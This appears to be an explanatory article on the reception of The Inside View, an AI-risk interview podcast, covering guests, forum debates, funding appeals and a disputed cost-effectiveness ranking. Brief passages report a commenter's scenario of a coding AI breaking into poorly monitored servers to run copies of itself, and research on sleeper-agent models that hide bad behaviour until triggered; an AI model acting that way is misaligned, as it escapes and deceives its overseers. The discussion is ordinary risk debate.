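# How the AI safety community received The Inside View podcast

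## What The Inside View was and where it stood among AI safety podcasts

The Inside View is an interview podcast about existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Michaël Trazzi started it in 2021 and conducted most of the interviews. The last one, with the researcher Owain Evans, was released on 23 August 2024, according to the show's Apple Podcasts page. Many guests worked on AI policy or AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them), but Trazzi also interviewed machine-learning academics who thought worries about extinction were misplaced.

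The podcast's name comes from forecasting. An inside view is a judgement based on the details of a problem, while an outside view is a prediction based on how similar past cases turned out. To guess when AI will match human programmers, a forecaster taking the outside view could look up how long earlier machines took to overtake human skill. One taking the inside view could reason about how current models learn and where they fail. On the show's website, Trazzi quotes a similar definition and explains that he wanted somewhere for people to discuss their own inside views on whether AI threatens humanity's survival. He did not require guests to take an inside view. One episode he recommends there is with Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts. Grace told another podcaster, Daniel Filan (2021), in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, that her project looks for clues to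 AI's future in places like the history of the cotton gin, a strongly outside-view approach.

Trazzi usually published each conversation as video on YouTube and as audio on podcast apps, often with a transcript on the show's own site. Most descriptions include a timed outline. Trazzi's pod.link page for *The Inside View* lists 30 episodes from November 2022 onward. Fifteen of them last an hour or more, including seven that last over two hours. The longest, with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, lasts nearly three. The list also includes a few pieces of three or four minutes, two of which explain essays by other people.

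Castbox lists 52 episodes of Trazzi's show, and another directory lists 54. The longer list includes two episodes, with Kellin Pelrine and Nina Rimsky, that are missing from the pod.link page, which would account for the difference. Both totals include the short explainers, a retrospective and a few conversations that other people conducted, so Trazzi conducted somewhat fewer interviews himself.

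*The Inside View* took a while to settle on a subject. Its first guest was Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, a grassroots collective that released open language models, followed by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher. According to Trazzi's episode notes, the next episodes covered contrarianism and psychedelics, AI art, brain-computer interfaces, the economics of AI-driven growth, NFTs, and a machine-learning computer that one guest had built for €25,000. In 2022 Trazzi turned to the debate over whether scaling, or making models bigger, is enough to reach human-level AI, and found many of his guests at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Then, between 19 August and 23 September, he published seven interviews, nearly all with people who worked on AI safety, forecasting or policy. After that, the show mostly kept to the topic on its website.

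Trazzi also posted interview highlights on LessWrong and the EA Forum, where most of the written reaction to the show appears. LessWrong is a forum where people publish and debate much of the writing on AI alignment. The EA Forum is the main forum of the effective altruism movement, which funds and debates much AI safety work. On both sites, readers vote on posts and comments, and the resulting score is called karma.

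### Beside AXRP, the FLI podcast and 80,000 Hours

The most similar podcast was AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, which Daniel Filan launched in December 2020 and describes as conversations with researchers about their papers. Part-time staff help with editing and transcription, and Filan takes donations through Patreon and Ko-fi. Trazzi funded The Inside View in a similar way, asking for support through Patreon, PayPal, cryptocurrency and Manifund, a website where projects ask for grants and donors explain their decisions in public.

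The other two shows belong to nonprofits. The FLI podcast is run by the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and The 80,000 Hours Podcast by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. When The 80,000 Hours Podcast released its own interview with Owain Evans, which Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) recorded on 30 June and 1 July 2026, it was advertising for a producer, a production coordinator and a special projects associate. It also covers a much wider range of topics. 80,000 Hours' *2025 Highlight-o-thon* has clips on biological risk and opposition to new housing as well as AI.

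| Show | Host | Backing | Guests | Typical subject | Years of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Inside View | Michaël Trazzi | Donations, including through Manifund and Patreon | Alignment and policy researchers, machine-learning academics, some sceptics of AI risk | The guest's own views on AI progress and risk; later, often a paper | 2021 to August 2024 |
| AXRP | Daniel Filan | Donations, including through Patreon and Ko-fi | Mostly researchers on AI risk | A paper or a line of research | December 2020 to at least February 2026 |
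| FLI podcast | Gus Docker; Lucas Perry on an earlier alignment series | Future of Life Institute | Researchers on AI risk, among others | AI risk and possible responses | To at least March 2024 |
| 80,000 Hours Podcast | Rob Wiblin, Zershaaneh Qureshi and others | 80,000 Hours, with a production team | Specialists on many global problems | AI above all, explained for non-specialists | To at least mid-2026 |

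At least eight people gave interviews to both Trazzi and Filan: Grace, Evans, Hubinger, Neel Nanda, Victoria Krakovna, Jesse Hoogland, Jeffrey Ladish and Alan Chan. Unlike Filan, Trazzi also interviewed Blake Richards, a McGill professor who holds that artificial general intelligence is not a coherent concept; Raphaël Millière, a philosopher who argued against the idea that scale is enough; and Joscha Bach. Another of Trazzi's guests, Breandan Considine, was a doctoral student much more optimistic about AI than most alignment researchers. In the episode notes, Trazzi wrote that he disagreed with many of Considine's assumptions, but that he sometimes invited people with differing inside views "so that everyone in the AI community can talk to each other more".

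The shared guests allow a comparison of interviewing styles, and Hubinger offers the clearest comparison because Filan and Trazzi both spoke to him in 2021. Filan (2021) kept him to one paper, on what happens when a trained model is itself an optimiser and its goal differs from the goal its designers used to select it. Lucas Perry, in *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, likewise organised an episode of the Future of Life Institute's alignment series around two of Hubinger's written works. In Trazzi's interview, that same paper is one of many topics. He begins with Hubinger's career and the programming language Hubinger wrote as a student, then turns to Hubinger's expectation that the first powerful AI systems will all be about equally well or badly aligned, and later asks which problems the field undervalues.

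The two interviews with Grace differ in the order of topics and the space given to each. Filan's episode centers on the survey of machine-learning researchers that she and her co-authors published in 2017, though it also covers AI Impacts' working methods and the arguments for catastrophe. He and Grace discuss who received the survey (people who had presented at two large conferences in 2015), how many answered (roughly 20%) and how much the answers depended on the wording. Respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years. When the question was about automating all occupations, which Grace regards as nearly the same thing, the figure was about 120 years. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, and those who had done so in North America expected it in 74. Filan then asks whether anyone should pay attention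 to the results, and Grace concedes that such gaps should undermine confidence in them "quite a lot".

Trazzi interviewed Katja Grace in September 2022, when she had a new survey out. They turned to the survey in the 56th minute and spent about half an hour on it, after discussing her case for slowing AI down, why she thought the subject was taboo, and her own estimate of the chance that AI destroys the world. The Future of Life Institute's *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers* (2024) falls between Trazzi's interview and Filan's. It spends 18 minutes on the surveys, then covers the next twenty years, extinction forecasts and arms races. Filan's interview is more useful for judging how far to trust the survey data, while Trazzi's is better on what Grace herself believes and why.

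The contrast had faded by the time of the Evans interview. In *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2024), Trazzi spends an hour and three quarters on two papers. One is about measuring what language models know about themselves and their circumstances, and the other is about conclusions that models draw from scattered training data without writing out the steps. The last half hour is more personal, with questions from Twitter about how Evans finds ideas and whether the work might speed up AI capabilities. The episode notes in Filan's *AXRP* feed for June 2025 show a conversation that also goes paper by paper, though Filan presses harder on method, including whether an experiment on introspection tests introspection or something else. A year later, Qureshi starts with more basic questions than either of them, asking Evans what his best-known finding is and why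 people care about it.

The description of The Inside View as the show about people's views, and AXRP as the show about papers, fits 2021 and 2022 well but the last year or so only loosely. In July and August 2023, Trazzi published a series of short interviews, most of them under 25 minutes, several with researchers who had papers at a large machine-learning conference. His second interview with Hubinger, in February 2024, is mostly about one paper.

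### The recommendation lists

In May 2022, before its burst of alignment interviews, the show drew little attention. Gaensbauer (2022) asked the EA Forum *What are your recommendations for technical AI alignment podcasts?* and got four answers. Three named AXRP, and the two with the most karma (6 and 3) put it first. Only one, a comment by jacquesthibs with 2 karma, mentioned The Inside View, which he said had "a couple of alignment relevant episodes so far". Four commenters are a tiny sample, and asking for technical podcasts favoured AXRP. Still, his description was fair, since only the Leahy and Hubinger episodes, among the early numbered ones, had alignment as their main subject. He seems to have stayed with the show, since a Jacques Thibodeau, presumably the same person, is among the Patreon supporters Trazzi thanked in August 2023.

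That autumn, Amplify Creative Grants, a small fund connected with the podcast Hear This Idea, announced on the EA Forum that it would give between $500 and $10,000 to podcasts and other media projects about the world's most pressing problems. The announcement listed The Inside View as an example of an existing podcast. Trazzi commented that he was flattered to be "among so many great podcasts" and offered advice to anyone thinking of starting one. The people who chose the examples made podcasts themselves and knew this small field well, so the mention is decent evidence that Trazzi's peers had noticed the show. But they mentioned it in a call for applicants, without judging whether it deserved money.

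AISafety.info, a site that introduces newcomers to AI safety, has an undated list of podcasts on the subject. The list must be from 2023 or later, because it includes audio versions of a blog that began that year. It sorts podcasts into those with many episodes on AI safety and those with fewer. The Inside View is in the first group, along with AXRP, the FLI podcast and the AI episodes of 80,000 Hours. About half of the eleven entries in that group are readings of essays, newsletters or course material, so The Inside View is one of about six where a newcomer could hear people talk about AI safety at length. The Dwarkesh Podcast, a general interview show, is in the second group. Because the groups are based on the number of relevant episodes, readers can infer little from them about a show's quality and nothing about the size of its audience.

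Lists like these are weak evidence of what people thought of a show, because a compiler who wants to be complete will add anything on topic without necessarily having heard much of it. A host's decision to give an episode over to another show is stronger evidence. Nathan Labenz did this on The Cognitive Revolution, where he re-ran Trazzi's interview with Evans as a "special crossover episode" titled *Leading Indicators of AI Danger*. However, Trazzi had done Labenz a similar favour in May 2024, when he put one of Labenz's interviews on The Inside View's feed and added a conversation with Labenz himself.

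## How forum readers responded to the interviews, 2021 to 2024

Forum comments are better evidence than recommendation lists of what people thought of the show, because a commenter has to say something about it. Trazzi's posts typically contained a few pages of quotes from the guest, sorted under headings.

Trazzi's post of his second interview with Connor Leahy, on 22 July 2022, got by far the most attention. It has 29 comments and 195 karma from 78 votes, according to *Conjecture (org)* on GreaterWrong, a website that mirrors LessWrong. Two months earlier, Trazzi had posted quotations from Ethan Caballero, a master's student at Mila who said that Google had much bigger language models than it had written about in papers. That post has 63 karma and 2 comments on GreaterWrong. A post that August about Ethan Perez's work on finding faults in language models has 26 karma and no comments, according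 to GreaterWrong's *Interviews*.

Trazzi's LessWrong profile, *Michaël Trazzi*, lists his top posts by score. The interviews on it are, in order, with Leahy, Caballero, Jesse Hoogland, Blake Richards, Victoria Krakovna, Katja Grace and Neel Nanda. The Perez post is missing, so the last five probably scored between 26 and 63. The list leaves out every 2021 interview, including the one with Evan Hubinger that June. Filan's episode with Hubinger, posted in February 2021, has 43 karma and 10 comments.

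In 2022, though, Trazzi's posts scored higher than the AXRP posts closest to them in date:

| Month | The Inside View | Karma, comments | Reading time | AXRP | Karma, comments | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Ethan Caballero | 63, 2 | 2 minutes | John Wentworth | 34, 1 | 58 minutes |
| July 2022 | Connor Leahy | 195, 29 | 14 minutes | Geoffrey Irving | 20, 0 | 37 minutes |
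| August 2022 | Ethan Perez | 26, 0 | 3 minutes | Daniel Ziegler | 16, 0 | 35 minutes |

Reading time probably explains some of the gap. Filan posts whole transcripts, and far more people will finish and vote on two minutes of quotations than on an hour of technical conversation. Trazzi's lead may also have shrunk later. His summer 2023 post on Hoogland ranks below the one on Caballero, which has 63, while Filan's July 2023 episode with Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, has 55.

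Trazzi's interview with Leahy has 195 karma, while none of the AXRP posts listed on GreaterWrong has more than 72 karma or 12 comments. The interview seems to have done well largely because readers already wanted to argue about Leahy, a well-known and divisive figure on LessWrong who had just founded Conjecture, a company working on alignment. His own announcement of the company, from April 2022, has 197 karma on LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* page.

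### The argument over Connor Leahy

Most of the 29 comments were about Leahy's motives. EleutherAI had trained and released open language models while its members said they were worried about AI risk, and now Leahy was running a for-profit company. The user lc wrote that this career was compatible with someone seeking status first and finding an altruistic justification afterwards. lc granted that EleutherAI might have done more good than harm, but found the pattern worrying in the head of an alignment organisation.

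Trazzi replied at length. He argued that people change their minds, that the community should be forgiving when they do, and that estimating EleutherAI's effects would be more useful than guessing at anyone's motives. He then estimated those effects using his own guesses, in units where −1 is the harm done by publishing the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He gave a range of −0.4 to −0.1 to the release of a large training dataset that AI labs went on to use, and 0.25 to 1 to the decision of four of EleutherAI's five core members to work on alignment. He added eight such ranges to get −1 to 3.275 and concluded that EleutherAI was "plausibly net good", though he acknowledged that probability ranges can't properly be added this way.

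In the same comment, Trazzi wrote that he had talked to Leahy for three hours and replayed the recording many times while editing, which gave him a clearer sense of where EleutherAI's members were coming from. He had started the interview with many questions about the group's impact and now had more positive or mixed evidence, though he may also have come to like Leahy.

He also asked what choice EleutherAI's members had once thousands of people had joined their chat server and volunteers had spent months on the models. A user called Ofer replied that the passage eloquently described a general way people might cause an existential catastrophe.

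lc had retracted the original comment about nine minutes before Trazzi's reply appeared. Another user had called such speculation about people's motives toxic and demoralising, saying it punished people for trying to do good. Ofer disagreed, arguing that the community needed to be able to discuss risky projects openly when the people running them had conflicts of interest. lc stood by the retraction, explaining that such criticism was neither kind nor necessary, even if true.

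A few readers engaged with what Leahy said. When another LessWrong user posted notes on the interview, one commenter responded to his suggestion to imagine the present as a horror film and ask when the audience would start screaming at the characters to react. Leahy thought GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E would already have them screaming. The commenter objected that a 1970s audience might have screamed just as loudly at SHRDLU, an early program that could converse about toy blocks but led nowhere. The test would measure what frightens people, which may have little to do with how close dangerous AI is.

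Another commenter was frustrated by Leahy's talk of "antimemes", ideas that by their nature are hard to take in or remember. Leahy credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, with a gift for noticing them, but the commenter complained that Leahy never said what they were, so nobody could test the claim. The complaint was about Leahy, though a listener might also want an interviewer to press a guest on this kind of vagueness.

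On the EA Forum, Trazzi introduced the same interview as especially relevant to donors who wanted to diversify their giving. The post got 34 karma and no comments.

### The sceptics

The post about Blake Richards led to a more focused argument, with 14 comments on the EA Forum, three of them by Trazzi. Richards, a McGill professor, wasn't very worried about extinction. He began his case against artificial general intelligence with the no free lunch theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm can beat all others on every possible task. He granted that those tasks include bizarre ones nobody needs done. He had only a hunch, not a proof, that AI systems would become good at a very wide range of the tasks people do care about, but not all of them.

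That hunch shaped his view of runaway self-improvement, the idea that an AI could build a smarter AI, which would then build an even smarter one. Richards expected that an AI that was very good at writing code would build another with the same skill. He saw no reason why the new system should also be better at everything else, such as manipulating people or escaping their control.

Trazzi disagreed with some of this. In the post, he wrote that he wanted to find out which arguments AI researchers outside the alignment community accept, and eventually what might convince them that existential risk is worth thinking about. He encouraged readers who knew such researchers to learn their positions well enough to argue for them, and then write them up.

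One commenter liked the post but objected to that reasoning. The commenter thought another reason to talk to sceptics was that they might be right, and worried that Trazzi had felt unable to say so on the EA Forum. Trazzi replied, in *All of Michaël Trazzi's Comments + Replies*, that talking to several sceptics had taught him "where AI Alignment arguments might be wrong or simply overconfident". He wrote that he hadn't felt any pressure and hadn't meant to suggest that the sceptics were right, but had wanted to show how the two groups could have a constructive conversation. He didn't say which arguments he now thought were wrong or overconfident, so his reply is good evidence that the interviews affected him but little evidence of how.

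The most detailed response came from a commenter whom another called Rohin, presumably Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher and an early guest on AXRP. He agreed with every quotation in the post but didn't see why any of them should make people less worried about AI. He suspected he and Richards differed on some points the quotations left open. For example, he thought an older design could have matched GPT-3 if someone had spent far more on computing power and data, and he wasn't sure Richards would agree.

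Another commenter quoted Richards from the transcript at greater length on self-improvement, and added a passage on manipulation that Trazzi had left out of the post. This commenter thought the passages did weaken the case for worry slightly, if Richards was right that AI systems would stay narrow. Shah mostly agreed with Richards that getting better at coding needn't improve an AI's other abilities, but he didn't think the danger depended on those abilities improving. He argued that a coding AI that was bad at manipulating people could still break into poorly monitored servers, run copies of itself there, and let the copies learn and plan.

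The commenter who quoted the transcript had also given reasons to doubt that AI would stay narrow. Language models could already write code and persuade people, and DeepMind had recently built Gato, a single model that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. Trazzi pointed out that Richards had used Gato as evidence for the opposite view. In Richards's reading of DeepMind's data, training on tasks from the same domain helped the model more with a new task than training on all the tasks together. If so, Gato's ability to do many things wasn't evidence that learning all of them makes a model better at each.

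The commenter edited the remark to add "Or is it?" and pointed readers to the discussion below it. Someone replying to Trazzi accepted the reading of Gato but said it was at most weak evidence against the idea that scale is all you need, and no evidence against AI risk.

Richards had said that he might come to believe scale is enough if bigger models, with the same design and the same kind of training data, stopped doing silly things however hard people tried to catch them out. In another attempt to answer him, a commenter suspected that humans make plenty of mistakes that would look just as silly coming from a machine, and suggested a quiz in which people guess whether an AI or a person made each mistake. The commenter admitted that the quiz might show that humans don't make such mistakes.

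No commenter wrote that Richards had made them less worried, but the thread narrowed the disagreement. Shah and Richards agreed on much about how AI systems worked in 2022 and differed mainly on whether AI has to be general to be dangerous.

### What readers said about the interviewing

Forum readers said very little about Trazzi's interviewing. In the comments on the Leahy and Richards posts, nobody criticised his preparation, interruptions or jokes, or compared him with Filan. This doesn't mean they approved. The posts consisted almost entirely of the guests' words and left out Trazzi's questions, so readers who didn't open the episode had no interviewing to judge.

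Apart from a few corrections to transcripts and survey figures, the clearest problem was that excerpts could leave out important context. The Richards post included a passage on long-term credit assignment, which means working out which of many earlier actions led to a much later result. Richards said that current AI systems couldn't do it. Shah wondered whether this was meant as a reason to think that powerful AI was far off, and listed ways around the problem, such as having people judge each step of the AI's reasoning. Another commenter argued that researchers at Uber had already solved a famous example, the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in 2018. Trazzi then explained, in a reply reproduced on his EA Forum profile, that Richards had mostly been describing his lab's research and hadn't offered it as an argument about powerful AI. The post left out the parts of the transcript that showed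 this.

Trazzi had a similar problem with probabilities. Under his post about Peter Wildeford, who forecasts nuclear risk among other things, he added a note calling the numbers "armchair forecasting" and asking people not to quote Wildeford on them. He wanted guests to share their intuitions without being extra careful. That policy was sensible for a conversation, but it was hard to expect readers to follow it when the post itself quoted the numbers.

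The Inside View's *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need* jokingly introduces Caballero as "the edgiest person at MILA" and the episode as the future "Edward Snowden moment of Deep Learning". The page links to two Reddit threads about the interview, which had five comments each. Including two comments on LessWrong, the interview received twelve comments, although it was one of Trazzi's best-scoring.

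### Scott Alexander's recommendation

Scott Alexander was the best-known writer to recommend the show. His blog, Astral Codex Ten, has many readers in the effective altruism and LessWrong communities. *Michael Trazzi*, a page in an index of the blog's archive, lists five mentions from July 2022 to July 2025. In one, Alexander calls Trazzi's YouTube channel "pretty high context" but a good way for people who know the basics to keep up with AI, and he especially recommends the episode with Leahy.

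Of these readers' comments, his remark about context came closest to judging the show as a whole, and it is as much a description as a criticism. It also fits the other evidence, since the people who argued under Trazzi's posts already knew who Leahy was and what Gato had done.

Alexander later linked to the Katja Grace interview, part of which was titled "Contra Scott Alexander On Slowing Down AI Progress". He wasn't sure that Grace disagreed with him, because he had meant his essay as an overview of different opinions, not a defence of one side. He still called the interview interesting and worth reading. Alexander had also written a post on "sleeper agents", AI models trained to hide bad behaviour until a trigger appears. In 2024, he pointed readers who had liked it to Trazzi's interview with Hubinger, the lead author of the research.

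## Whether the show reached enough people: the 2024 funding appeal and the 2025 ranking

Early in 2024, Trazzi asked donors on Manifund for $40,000 to publish 52 videos in a year, some interviews and some explainers about alignment research. He worked alone, so the money would mostly pay his salary, with some left for outside help and travel to in-person interviews. If he raised less, he would make proportionally fewer videos, so with half the money he would make 26.

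He told donors that most episodes got 500 to 1,000 plays, where a play is one download or one person listening for more than a minute. He also named three popular episodes:

| Guest | Plays | YouTube views |
|---|---|---|
| Joscha Bach | 3,000 | 35,000 |
| Robert Miles | 1,300 | 35,000 |
| Connor Leahy | 1,200 | 16,000 |

Sixteen people supported Trazzi on Patreon, giving about $100 a month in total. In 2025, he wrote in *Grow an AI Safety Tiktok Channel to Reach Tens of Millions* that his YouTube channel had received 470,000 views over its lifetime. The three interviews in the table account for nearly a fifth of that total, which also includes views of explainers and a documentary.

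Trazzi's list of transactions on Manifund shows $15,269 in gifts to the 52-video project. That total includes $1,500 from Trazzi himself and $4,000 that Ryan Kidd, a director of the AI safety training programme MATS, meant for the documentary. Excluding those two sums, donors gave $9,769 for the videos, a little under a quarter of the target.

At the rate Trazzi had promised, this would buy about 13 videos. He published 23 in May and June alone, including eight walkthroughs of papers, four animated explainers, some mental health advice for people working on AI risk, and a series in which he talked to an AI therapist every day for a week. Interviews were a small part of his work that year. In his August update, he listed one with Nathan Labenz, some editing of one with Ethan Perez, and the Owain Evans conversation he was about to release. Donors got more videos than they had paid for, but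 few of the long conversations the show was known for. Trazzi wrote "closing project" in his final report on the project.

### What donors and listeners wrote

Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, gave a token amount to help the project past its $500 minimum. He said he hadn't listened to much of the show. He thought the guests were good and the production looked good at a glance, but he was worried about the "low-ish view counts" on YouTube and unsure whether the videos had helped anyone. He could imagine giving a lot more if further research or testimonials resolved that doubt.

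Cameron Holmes, who came to alignment as an outsider, had watched or listened to most of the episodes and explainers. Holmes credited the show with explaining the field and its key concepts beyond what Robert Miles's explainer videos on YouTube had done. Kunvar Thaman had heard almost every episode from 2022 and 2023 and had recommended many of them. Thaman named The Inside View as a go-to AI podcast alongside the Dwarkesh Podcast and Machine Learning Street Talk, and thought it especially useful to people early in an AI safety career. Thaman, who gave $500, thought the view counts were low because of weak marketing, not poor production.

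These are good answers to Chen's question about usefulness, but they come from two people, and Holmes had supported the show on Patreon since the beginning. A third admirer, Emil Wallner, called it one of the best podcasts for the AI safety community. He had been a guest twice and hoped to come back.

Later that year Trazzi asked similar questions about someone else's funding appeal. Liron Shapira was raising money on Manifund for Doom Debates, a show about whether AI will kill everyone, and reported more than 1,000 "views and listens" per episode after two months. Trazzi asked how many of those were listens and how much of an episode the average viewer watched. In a later comment he asked what Shapira expected people to do once they had understood the arguments, and he eventually gave $20.

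### The ranking

On 5 September 2025, Trazzi (2025) asked the EA Forum in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* whether anyone had published cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety charities. GiveWell publishes such estimates for global health charities, and Trazzi thought even rough numbers would help donors.

A week later there were some, and they covered his own channel. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, compared about ten channels by how much worthwhile viewing each produced per dollar. Abramovitch, who recommends grants through Manifund, did most of the scoring. In the version for Manifund's newsletter, Chen explained that videos were among the site's most popular projects and that he wanted better estimates of what they achieved. The formula is:

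Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. Where a creator hadn't sent data, Abramovitch assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video. The other three terms are scores that he assigned himself:

- **Audience** is 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world, and higher for people with more influence, more talent or a career decision ahead of them.
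- **Fidelity** is how much a minute of the video is worth, in importance and clarity, compared with a minute of an average Robert Miles video. If someone would trade two minutes of a video for one of Miles's, it scores 0.5.
- **Alignment** runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how closely the message matches what the evaluator most wants viewers to hear.

Abramovitch then divided the adjusted minutes by cost, including the creator's time even if unpaid. He found that good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, he calculated that paying people the average world wage to watch would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

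The Inside View's YouTube channel got an overall quality score of 0.2. Robert Miles's channel scored 60 times as high, and Labenz's podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, scored 12 times as high. Trazzi thought his channel's score should be 2.7.

Estimates of total viewing time depend heavily on the average share of a video that people watch. A two-hour interview with 35,000 views, as many as Bach's and Miles's, would total 4.2 million minutes if everyone watched to the end. At Abramovitch's default of 33%, the total would be 1,386,000 minutes. But Trazzi reported that viewers of his most popular podcasts watched only 12% on average, which gives 504,000 minutes, or a little over 14 minutes per view.

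| Share watched | Minutes watched | Adjusted, at 0.2 | Adjusted, at 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 504,000 | 100,800 | 1,360,800 |
| 33% | 1,386,000 | 277,200 | 3,742,200 |

If the interview took Trazzi a week, it cost $2,000 at the rate he asked for in a later grant. With his 12%, that gives about 50 adjusted minutes per dollar using Abramovitch's score and about 680 using Trazzi's. The first figure is well below the range Abramovitch expected of a good channel, and the second is more than twice the top of that range. So whether one of Trazzi's most popular interviews was a poor or an excellent use of money depends on which score is used. An ordinary episode, with a much smaller audience, would do worse on either score.

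### The dispute over the 0.2

Trazzi got to 2.7 by multiplying an audience score of 6, a fidelity score of 0.45 and an alignment score of 1. As he acknowledged, the alignment score is almost automatic, because a creator will usually agree with his own message. But even if a donor halved that score, the result would be nearly seven times Abramovitch's.

He based the audience score partly on advertising rates. Drew Spartz, who makes the channel AI Species, had suggested in the comments that the price advertisers pay shows how much influence a creator has over viewers. Trazzi's advertisers paid an average of $14.80 per thousand plays with ads. One website, which he admitted was the first he had found, put that near or above the top 2.5% of rates in the US and UK. The measure is also flawed because advertisers want viewers who will buy things. As Abramovitch pointed out in another context, someone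 trying to reduce AI risk would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami.

Trazzi also wrote that "quite a few people" from MATS and AI safety organisations had told him they discovered AI safety through his podcast. This is the most relevant evidence he offered, because bringing people into the field is much of what donors want from a show like his. He called the evidence anecdotal and gave no names or numbers.

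Trazzi based his argument about fidelity on Labenz's plan to run Trazzi's interview with Hubinger on The Cognitive Revolution. Labenz ended up running Trazzi's interview with Evans instead. If Labenz was happy to publish the same conversation, Trazzi asked, how could Labenz's content be 12 times better? The argument works for those episodes, but Labenz chose from the best of the show, and the score covers the whole channel. The same interview can also reach a more valuable audience on one channel than on another. Trazzi allowed for some of this by rating his less technical interviews lower, at about the level of Doom Debates.

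Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed that 0.2 was "pretty unreasonable" and out of line with the scores for other channels. He would have guessed that the show was niche enough that many of its viewers were already interested in AI safety. Nanda had been a guest, so he knew the show but wasn't a disinterested judge. Other readers also seem to have found the objections worthwhile. Trazzi's long comment criticising the data and the scores has 86 karma, far more than any other comment in the thread, while the post has 194.

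Abramovitch defended his scores in the EA Forum thread. He wrote that he had watched a lot of AI safety videos to arrive at them, and that anyone who disagreed could copy the spreadsheet and enter different numbers. He explained that audience quality accounted for most of the differences, and that Trazzi's fidelity score was low because he was "just posting clips of other podcasts".

Neither explanation fits the interviews well. Trazzi posted the clips of other people's podcasts on TikTok, which Abramovitch had scored separately. Abramovitch told another commenter that he had given every channel at least a 2 for audience, so The Inside View's fidelity and alignment scores must multiply to 0.1 or less for it to finish at 0.2. Trazzi noted that, leaving Miles aside, his two channels were the only ones with a fidelity score below 0.3. Abramovitch may have had good reasons for scoring the interviews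 this low, but he didn't give them in the thread.

He had also criticised Trazzi's TikTok grant on Manifund a few weeks earlier. In the thread he apologised for singling Trazzi out over what he saw as wasteful spending across effective altruism, and denied adjusting the weights to rank Trazzi lower. He wrote that he and Chen had planned the ranking before Trazzi asked for the grant, and that other creators had also objected to the method.

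### The poll of about fifty people

Miles's audience score was 12, the highest by a wide margin, and Abramovitch based it largely on an informal poll. He asked about 50 people who their favourite AI safety creator was, or which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone mentioned Miles first. Three people told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos.

When Trazzi asked who these people were, Abramovitch said he had spent three days questioning anyone who seemed friendly at Mox, a San Francisco venue connected with Manifund, and at a social event called Taco Tuesday. He found about 46 of them this way, and the other four were acquaintances in AI safety whom he had messaged. He granted that this tilted the sample towards San Francisco and people already close to the field. The next most popular answers were The Cognitive Revolution and AI in Context, a channel run by 80,000 Hours.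 Abramovitch didn't report whether anyone had named Trazzi.

Trazzi thought the question favoured Miles, who for years had been almost the only person making talking-head videos about AI safety. A bigger problem is that a creator's fame among valuable people doesn't show how valuable their average viewer is. Nobody in the poll named Dwarkesh Patel, for example, but Chen thought he had the strongest audience of anyone, with heads of state among his fans, and Abramovitch agreed that his audience was of very high quality. The poll is decent evidence that Miles was the best-known AI safety YouTuber in one San Francisco circle, but it is little evidence of who was watching The Inside View.

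Trazzi softened somewhat after hearing who was in the sample. He now thought Abramovitch was asking how to get AI safety ideas cheaply to the sort of people who attend Taco Tuesday and might become good researchers. Given that aim, he could see why Miles and The Cognitive Revolution had scored well.

### Views and costs

The less subjective half of the formula had problems too. Abramovitch and Chen credited the Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast with 17 million views at a cost of $500,000. Trazzi pointed out that the 17 million views were for FLI's entire YouTube channel, and that about 12 million of them came from three videos on autonomous weapons and nuclear war. He counted about 1 million views on the podcast's own playlist. Abramovitch confirmed that he had used the whole channel and said the estimate had a wide margin of error.

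This matters for The Inside View because Michael Dickens posted a second ranking in the comments, which left out the quality scores and counted only views per dollar. The FLI podcast got 35, and The Inside View got 7, the same as Robert Miles and slightly more than Rational Animations, a studio that had spent over $4 million. If $500,000 was the cost of the FLI podcast alone and it had 1 million views, its figure drops to 2, below The Inside View's.

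The tie with Miles makes Trazzi's result look better than it was. Abramovitch had estimated Miles's costs at $1 million, assuming $100,000 a year for ten years. Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000 in grants, and that most of the time people spent watching him was on another channel, Computerphile, which Abramovitch hadn't counted. He estimated that the ranking understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12. Chen defended the $1 million figure as an attempt to include unpaid time. Even with that figure, adding the Computerphile videos would put Miles well ahead of Trazzi before any adjustment for quality.

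Trazzi complained about the 33% default even though correcting it would lower the totals of every long podcast, including his own. He also suspected that some podcasts in the ranking had bought views through advertising. He wrote that a video with 20,000 views and only 50 likes has 20 to 40 times fewer likes than expected. Abramovitch didn't object to the advertising, since the money spent on ads already counted as a cost, and he noted that The Cognitive Revolution advertised. Nanda doubted that viewers who hadn't chosen to watch a video were worth as much as those who had, and Chen agreed.

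Trazzi had seen a draft and offered to help if Chen and Abramovitch delayed publication. Chen replied that together they were spending about a quarter of one full-time job on the project and preferred to publish often and take corrections in public. That is reasonable for a first attempt, and Abramovitch warned that the post shouldn't cause large shifts in funding. But a donor who looked only at the first version would have seen the FLI podcast far ahead of The Inside View, partly because the FLI podcast's count included views of other videos.

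### Minutes watched and what viewers did next

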